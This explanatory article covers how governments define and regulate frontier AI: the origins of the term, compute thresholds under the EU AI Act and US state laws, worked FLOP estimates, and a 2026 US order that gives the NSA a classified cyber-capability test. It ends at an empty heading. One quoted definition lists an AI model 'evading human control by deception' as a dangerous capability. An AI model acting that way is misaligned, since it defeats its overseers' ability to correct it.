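# Frontier AI as a concern of governments: economies, national security and access

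## What frontier AI is and how governments took up the term

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A handful of companies make them, and the leading ones are American. Researchers and companies gave the term its current meaning in 2023, and governments adopted it within months. Officials have since come to see these models as a source of both national strength and national danger, and in 2026 access to them became an issue between governments.

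### Models, weights and access

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as translating a contract or writing software, though its developer did not build it specifically for any of them. Researchers also use the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. Narrow systems are built for one task, as AlphaGo was for playing Go and AlphaFold was for predicting the shapes of proteins.

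A model contains a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out random. During pre-training, the model takes in millions or billions of documents and predicts each next word, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error to make the right word more likely. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, carefully chosen set of material to steer it towards particular tasks and the behaviour they want. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for a summit in November 2023, describes training this way. At that time, pre-training used the vast majority of the computing power, but developers have since put more of it into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success.

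The usual measure of frontier AI development is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 of 2023 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Companies spend money on such increases because models get predictably better at predicting the next word with more compute and data. Particular abilities are much harder to forecast, so a developer can estimate the next model's average performance without knowing whether it will be able to break into a bank's computer systems.

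The UK government estimated that the best AI models of 2023 cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and it expected later ones to cost hundreds of millions or more. Running a finished model costs a tiny fraction of that, so many more people can misuse a powerful model than can build one.

Most people who use the strongest models never have a copy of the weights. They send text to the company's servers, through a chat page or an interface for other programs (an API), and the servers send back an answer. This lets the company refuse customers, watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and sufficient hardware can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to run. Publication lowers the price of good AI and lets academics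 study large models that they could not afford to train. For these reasons, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called it an important public good, but they advised developers to hold back potentially dangerous models until they could release them safely.

Two episodes from early 2023 in the same paper show how quickly developers can lose control of their models. In February Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them; within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. In March a group at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. The group soon took the result, Alpaca, offline over cost and safety, but the code and instructions stayed public. Alpaca was an early case of distillation,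 which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires no access to the stronger model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secure can still lose some of its lead when others train on its model's answers.

In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by some months. This broadly matches what officials expected in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, that a few companies with the necessary resources would lead and open models would improve behind them.

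### Where the word came from

Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog history of the term "frontier AI", traces it to news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese. In March of that year, *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic papers it found, from 2019, were also by Chinese authors, on medicine and on finance. In these texts "frontier" had its ordinary meaning of leading-edge and did not particularly suggest danger. These uses predate OpenAI's, although Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science policy, complained before the 2023 summit that OpenAI had coined the term.

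In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues added danger to the definition of frontier AI. They defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe ...", such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon or evading human control by deception. Stilgoe had a point about the industry's part in this, since four of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft, though most worked at universities and research institutes.

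*Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models as those that could have dangerous abilities. It did not identify any model then on the market as having them, so on a strict reading the category may have been empty when it was named. The paper argued that rules should apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards can fail, and a model can spread before anyone has found the problem. It therefore advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify, and suggested very large training compute, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP, as a first way of identifying them. It also acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Some of its authors preferred a definition that covered any attempt to develop new and broad capabilities, so that officials would not have to judge danger at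 the outset.

Twenty days after the paper, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body and adopted a definition close to that alternative. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as "large-scale machine-learning models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition does not mention danger. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models "as defined by the Forum", so the founders also set the terms on which a rival could join.

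The British government defined frontier AI in both ways in autumn 2023. In April it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce and defined the new term by danger, closely following a blog post by three of the July authors. The discussion paper for the summit then left danger out of the definition, describing frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The paper excluded narrow systems, however powerful.

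The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration keeps the British comparison with today's most advanced models and adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It does not explain how a narrow system could match a general one. The signatories were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to suit them, but the declaration was not binding. A smaller group discussed safety testing on the second day. Its participants, listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), included companies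 such as Anthropic, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI, as well as the European Union and ten countries, but not China.

In the same week, Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute and the United States announced its own institute to evaluate the most advanced models, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it tests leading systems before and after release in areas including hacking, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour, and works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

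### Testing the definitions

The four definitions agree about a new, general and alarming model that beats everything else. They come apart on less convenient cases.

| Case | Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | UK discussion paper | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best model, unchanged and still in use | In, if it could do severe harm | Out | Out | Out |
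| A new general model that only equals the leader | In, if it could do severe harm | Out | In | In |
| A narrow model that designs toxic compounds | Out | Out | Out | In, if it counts as matching the most advanced models |
| A new leader in which testers have found no danger | In, while hidden danger remains plausible | In | In | In |

If frontier AI is defined relative to the best models of the day, a model can leave the category without becoming any less capable. Suppose a model leads the field in January and rivals overtake it in June. Its weights are the same, and a criminal can still do with it in July whatever was possible in January. It may even have become more capable, because users find better prompts, customers fine-tune it on new data, and programmers connect it to what Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* calls "harnesses", software that lets it operate a computer. Many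 of these improvements are cheap. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models of a given moment, and warns that models behind the frontier can be dangerous too.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the category. A government that wants to examine systems nobody yet understands can reasonably drop a model from the category after a year of public use, because many people will have probed it by then. But if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it, it doesn't matter how the model with that ability ranks against others.

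Another problem with the Forum's 2023 wording is that, read literally, it covers only models that surpass every existing model, so a company that matches its competitors has not built a frontier model. A later Forum definition, quoted in Palladium's *Frontier Panic*, compares a model with those that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Under this much looser test, a model six months behind the leader can qualify, and so could an open-weight model that trails by a few months.

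A definition based on danger also shifts over time, though for a better reason. Anderljung and colleagues called theirs "a dynamic category", because a model might drop out of it as society's defences improved. The same hacking tool, for example, is less dangerous to a hospital network that has repaired its software. But someone has to judge the danger, often before the model exists, and Anderljung and colleagues expected such estimates to be difficult and contentious. A ranking is easier to establish, which is probably why the drafters of a diplomatic text chose one. Belfield combined the two approaches, limiting the term to models that use the most training compute yet and may also pose risks to national security.

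### Objections to the word

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for the rejection of "so-called 'frontier AI'". Other critics have objected to the word's history and to the companies that profit from it. Jacobin's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), also published on Schneier on Security, says that talk of open frontiers gave Americans a "permission structure" for conquest and exploitation. It accuses the owners of large technology companies of using the same image to declare themselves accountable to no one. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave a talk titled *Misdirection frontier models 2026* (2026). Jernite attributed the leading developers' position to capital, market power and their hold on user data as well as to technique, and pointed to their influence over what the public takes "AI" to be.

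The *Oxford English Dictionary* glosses the adjective "frontier" as "pioneering, innovative", so a regulator who applies it to a product also praises the product. Efficiency and transparency have frontiers too, as Jernite pointed out, and the companies with the largest models do not necessarily lead in either.

Critics also objected to which risks received attention. Stilgoe called those on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary". Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from systems already used in policing and job interviews, many of which he said were inaccurate and prejudiced against women and people of colour. Many such systems are narrow and unremarkable, and the British definition deliberately excludes them.

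The word "imaginary" no longer fits. By 2026 the United States had an executive order under which the director of the National Security Agency designates models for their advanced cyber capabilities. The worry that frontier rules distract from existing harms is harder to settle. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should deal urgently with the harms of existing systems and presented frontier rules as an addition. American states have since legislated on both. The Center for Data Innovation points to rules in Colorado, Illinois and California on discrimination and automated decisions, which apply to how people use a system, while frontier laws cover mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. One kind of law has not prevented the other, although a legislature's time is limited and nobody can say what it would have passed otherwise.

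Defenders of a separate category for frontier models argue that these models are the least understood. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that safeguards belong at the frontier because society is likely to be least prepared there. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* answers the related charge that thinking about future systems feeds hype. It defends such thinking as long as it is humble about what anyone can know and keeps to futures that present knowledge can illuminate. This reasoning supports having some name for the newest and least understood models, but not the word "frontier" in particular, and lawmakers have used other terms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists "dual-use foundation models" in a 2023 US executive order and "general-purpose AI models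 with systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act, and cautions that the terms are not synonymous.

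## How laws decide which models count as frontier

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models need a test that a company can apply to its own model, ideally before training it. The most common test is the amount of compute used to train the model. Some laws also consider the developer's revenue, and some let an authority designate a particular model or add its own criteria.

| Law | Compute line | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
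|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can designate a model below the line or release one above it | In application since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
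| Illinois, SB 315 | On California's pattern | On California's pattern, plus independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Criteria set by the science minister | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |

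### The European Union

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for models to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and does not use the word "frontier". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, contains the two definitions behind this phrase. Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". That impact must come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

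The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter this tier. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can contest the presumption. The developer estimates the model's training compute before the main training run starts and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the compute threshold. With the notification, it may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model will not be among the most advanced. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue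 while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for excluding a model from the category, because it regards them as a duty of developers whose models are already in it.

The compute threshold is fixed, but the Commission states in the same guidelines that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A company that trained a model in 2026 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what GPT-4 took in 2023, would have to notify the Commission, but it could reasonably argue that its model no longer matches the leading ones.

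Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the annex, lists the criteria the Commission uses for the second route. They include the model's number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, the compute used to train it, its kinds of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Another criterion is the model's reach, and the law presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that the compute threshold has missed. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model, if it has new reasons.

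Both routes apply only to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's working test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets the test but does not count as general-purpose, because it performs only one task.

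All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Developers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, with no exemption for open-source releases. The duties have applied since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's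 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The American states and South Korea

The 10²⁶ threshold entered American law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training a model above that threshold had to report to the federal government on the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

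Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, which used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold, and asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they delivered *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which sorted the possible thresholds into four kinds: the size of the developer, the cost of the model, its measured performance and its effect on society. Newsom signed a second bill, SB 53, that September.

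California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California has no procedure for designating a model as frontier if it is below the compute threshold. From 2027, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

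The revenue test spares start-ups the heaviest paperwork, but it has little to do with danger. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on a company's general size, such as headcount or turnover. They noted that these can miss a small company with very influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and can cover a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by requiring both a frontier model and high revenue, but it doesn't solve the first. A well-funded laboratory with no product on sale could train the most powerful model in the world and face only California's lighter duties.

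New York's RAISE Act now follows California closely. The legislature's original June 2025 version measured developers by their spending on compute, but the governor negotiated a change to the $500 million revenue test. In November 2026, the trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the state had opened registration for large developers, who will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

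South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system whose cumulative training compute passes 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set by decree. The decree limits this duty to systems that also meet criteria issued by the science minister, who considers the state of the technology and the degree of risk. Passing the compute threshold is therefore not enough on its own in Korea, whereas in Europe it is enough unless the developer proves otherwise.

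### Working out the number

For a language model, engineers usually estimate training compute with one multiplication:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations performed for each parameter on each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how the parameter should change takes about four more.

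The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below California's.

DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, so the estimate of its training compute uses the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

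Both models are from 2024, and the calculation is easy because their developers published the parameter and token counts. The leading American companies no longer publish these figures, but some Chinese developers still do. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026. The formula gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations for GLM-5, which is also below the EU threshold.

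These estimates cover only pre-training, but the legal totals include more. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 sample answers and keeps the best ten for training, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge. Reinforcement learning generates many attempts, so a model can be well below the threshold after pre-training and cross it later.

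Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold of 10²⁵.

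In the Commission's view, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the large Llama model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

### Distilled models

A distilled model is trained on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of that model's ability with little compute. Under the EU guidelines, its developer must count the compute used to generate those answers, unless they are publicly available, but does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model.

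A hypothetical large model with 400 billion active parameters would use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens of answers, because generating text takes only two operations per parameter for each token. Training a model of 30 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, including those answers, would use another 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the EU threshold. This excludes the compute used to train the large model, even if that was 10²⁶ FLOP.

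The guidelines are less clear when one company makes both the large model and the small one distilled from it. They treat everything a developer builds from its main training run as the same model, so the small model might count as part of the large one, but they also mention that distillation makes a model's boundaries hard to draw. A developer that distils a competitor's model should count the compute used to generate that model's answers, but it usually can't easily estimate this because it doesn't know how many parameters produced them.

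A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A small model could therefore be covered because of the ability it inherits from a larger one, though a regulator would have to show where its training data came from.

### Heavy computation at the time of use

A finished model can do better with more computing power for each question, which lets it write out a long chain of reasoning or make hundreds of attempts and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls this the loophole that researchers have identified most clearly and lawmakers have addressed least. The paper reviews the EU Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and finds that their thresholds all ignore it. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training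 in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that can sample and reason at length. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the ratio surely differs between tasks. The reduction in training compute should be largest where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or the search for software flaws.

Including the computation used to run a model in the threshold would be awkward. Customers can run the same model with very different budgets, so the total depends on how the model is used, and the developer of an open-weight model never sees it. Having to pay for every attempt is also a partial safeguard. An authority that designates models individually can account for this computation more easily. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tools under Annex XIII, and could test the model with a generous computing budget before deciding.

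### ESM3, a protein model

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the American company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its shape or keywords describing its function, and the model fills in the rest, so it can be used to design proteins that do not occur in nature. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that, for practical purposes, the AI Act does not cover ESM3.

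The European Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as the sign of a general-purpose model. ESM3 does many different things with proteins but does not produce human language, and the guidelines' examples of excluded models include one trained to model physical systems. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk only if it is general-purpose, so it seems unable to designate ESM3. Yet Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists "biological sequences" among the inputs the Commission should consider, so its drafters evidently had models of this kind in mind.

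Qureshi and colleagues give a training compute of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. But the usual formula gives only 6.5 × 10²¹ for a model of that size trained on the 771 billion tokens they report. The larger figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which users can reach only through the company's servers. The correction matters because the open version worried them most. It falls below even the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, so removing the language requirement would not automatically make it count as one.

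The largest ESM3 model's training compute was about ten times the threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models, but about a hundredth of the single threshold in California's law.

How much this gap matters depends on how dangerous the model is, and there is little evidence about that. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They describe those judgements as subjective and did no experiments. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk, since an attacker still needs materials and a working laboratory. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly or rewrite its guidelines, which it can do without new legislation. A more thorough remedy would be to amend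 the Act so that a model can count as a systemic risk without being general-purpose.

### The case for compute and the objections

Regulators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and defenders of this approach give several reasons for preferring it to more direct measures.

The most practical argument for compute thresholds is timing. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company knows its compute budget before it starts training, but can test a model only after building it and observe its effects only after release. Some duties are useless if they apply too late. For example, a developer that learns after release that it should have guarded the weights can do nothing about copies already made. Critics reply that a growing share of the work now comes after pre-training. This makes the early estimate less certain, but it is still useful because the company has to budget for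 reinforcement learning too.

Compute is also physical, which makes it easier to regulate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises the usual argument that large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, that governments can restrict the supply of chips, and that operations can be counted. In principle, an outsider could check a company's claim. But Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Bommasani and colleagues cite as a warning an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many did not comply. Cloud companies' billing records could help. In cooperative settings, software has identified AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody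 has systematically tested it against a customer trying to hide the training.

Defenders add that a high threshold catches few firms and leaves universities and start-ups alone. That was true when the EU adopted its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) spoke of "a handful of companies". Current counts are higher but unreliable. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, citing the research institute Epoch AI, reported 12 notable models above the threshold in April 2026. Its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) then reported more than 30. The two figures probably come from different lists, since developers did not train 18 large models in a month. The higher figure is more plausible, because Epoch AI had already counted over 30 by June 2025, and it is probably too low by now. There is no comparable count for the 10²⁶ threshold, only estimates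 for individual models, such as Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. All such totals are partly guesswork because the leading companies keep their compute figures private.

The EU threshold is quickly becoming outdated. By Ansari's account, the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, a rate at which it grows tenfold in 20 months. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed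 to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. The consolidated text of July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

Whether compute predicts capability matters more than all of this. According to a recital of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Compute predicts capability fairly well across several orders of magnitude, as no model trained on 10²¹ FLOP competes with one trained on 10²⁵. But it is a poor predictor near the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of the large Llama model and beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, yet the EU's presumption covers only the Llama model.

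Changing the compute threshold would not fix both errors. A higher threshold would exempt models that took a lot of compute to train but have since fallen behind, as France and Germany want, but it would leave efficient models like DeepSeek's even further below the line. A lower one would cover those efficient models along with dozens of harmless ones. The EU can correct individual errors, because a developer can argue that its model should be exempt and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed. California can make neither correction unless its legislature acts. The Commission's designations depend on its criteria, however, and LexisNexis reported that it had postponed further work on them.

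Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the focus on the most advanced models as well as to how laws identify them. They argue that a mediocre model used across hiring or lending could also pose a systemic risk, because it could discriminate on an enormous scale. They note that in finance, systemic risk lies in the connections between institutions. This is a fair criticism of the EU's use of the term "systemic risk", and Annex XIII partly addresses it by counting business users. It applies less to California's law, which is meant to address catastrophes rather than every harm AI can cause.

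Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it probably works best, if used at all, as "an initial filter", an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. They considered tests of dangerous abilities promising but doubted that existing ones were reliable enough. A law built this way would require an examination of every model above a modest amount of compute and attach heavy duties only to those found to be dangerous. The United States moved towards the second part of this approach in 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which bases its category on what a model can do in cyberspace.

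## The American test of cyber capability and its classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Attackers can use such flaws to break into systems, but defenders can repair them if they learn of them first. The order is meant to give defenders early access to the strongest models. It classifies a model as a "covered frontier model" based on how well it can hack, and does not mention training compute or revenue.

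Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version in May, hours before the ceremony. That version would have allowed a preview period of 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, and the final one allows 30. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

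### The steps in Section 3

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system in Section 3. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as covered. The order names no other criterion for covering a model.

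The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The wording does not make clear whether the determination means setting the threshold or judging a particular model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn its model's score.

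The rest is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government then select "trusted partners" to use the model early, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

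Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that only part of this is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right that a company can't refuse the label, and the order provides no appeal. But the label alone imposes no duty, and the NSA can't realistically test an unreleased model unless its developer hands it over. A company that stays out of the program would probably face designation only after release, when the NSA can use the model like any other customer.

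Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Section 5 preserves every power agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

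### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the government's 30 days of access come before developers plan to release a model to "other trusted partners", and the word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first such partner. Many reports instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release, including O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, an Associated Press story. Breaking Defense wrote of 30 days "prior to publication" in which officials and partners would both have the model.

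The order lets the government have a model alone for up to 30 days but sets no length for the next stage, when partners such as banks and power companies might receive it, so the total delay before public release can exceed 30 days. If a developer hands over a model on 5 March, the government can have it alone until 4 April. If the partners then get two weeks to look for flaws in their own systems, the public release comes on 18 April, 44 days after the handover. On the common reading, the public would have the model on 4 April. The order also doesn't explain how to count the 30 days if a developer wants to release a model directly to the public.

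The framework that officials later wrote may count the days differently. Press accounts of it again describe access for up to 30 days before release, but the document is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials changed the rule or reporters left out detail when describing it.

### Comparison with compute rules

A test can directly measure the hacking ability that governments fear, so it can catch the efficient and distilled models that a compute threshold misses. It can also account for heavy computation at the time of use, though whether the NSA's testers do this is not public. The NSA can raise or lower its threshold as models improve, without waiting for a legislature.

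The test's drawback is that it covers only one danger. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition, as would a protein-design model like ESM3. A compute threshold is crude, but it covers any model above it, whatever danger that model turns out to pose.

The test also comes later than a compute estimate, because the NSA needs a working model. The order allows conversations about models still under development, but officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.

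The questions, threshold and results of the NSA's test are all secret. Outsiders have to trust companies' compute figures too, but anyone can read a compute rule, and a company can work out for itself which side of the threshold it is on. Liu's main criticism is that one agency both sets and applies the standard, and nobody with the expertise to catch a mistake can check it. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, because they take no money from AI developers. These centres would be well placed to find technical errors, but they are less independent of the NSA, since it belongs to the Defense Department, which pays for much of their work.

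Before the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation had advised the government, in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), to select developers for review instead of individual models. The group argued that a system's abilities now depend on the underlying model, the software around it and computing power, so an assessment of one model can soon be out of date. This is a good reason to test again after an upgrade. But the government would still need a criterion for selecting developers, and the obvious candidates are compute and revenue.

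### The civilian testers

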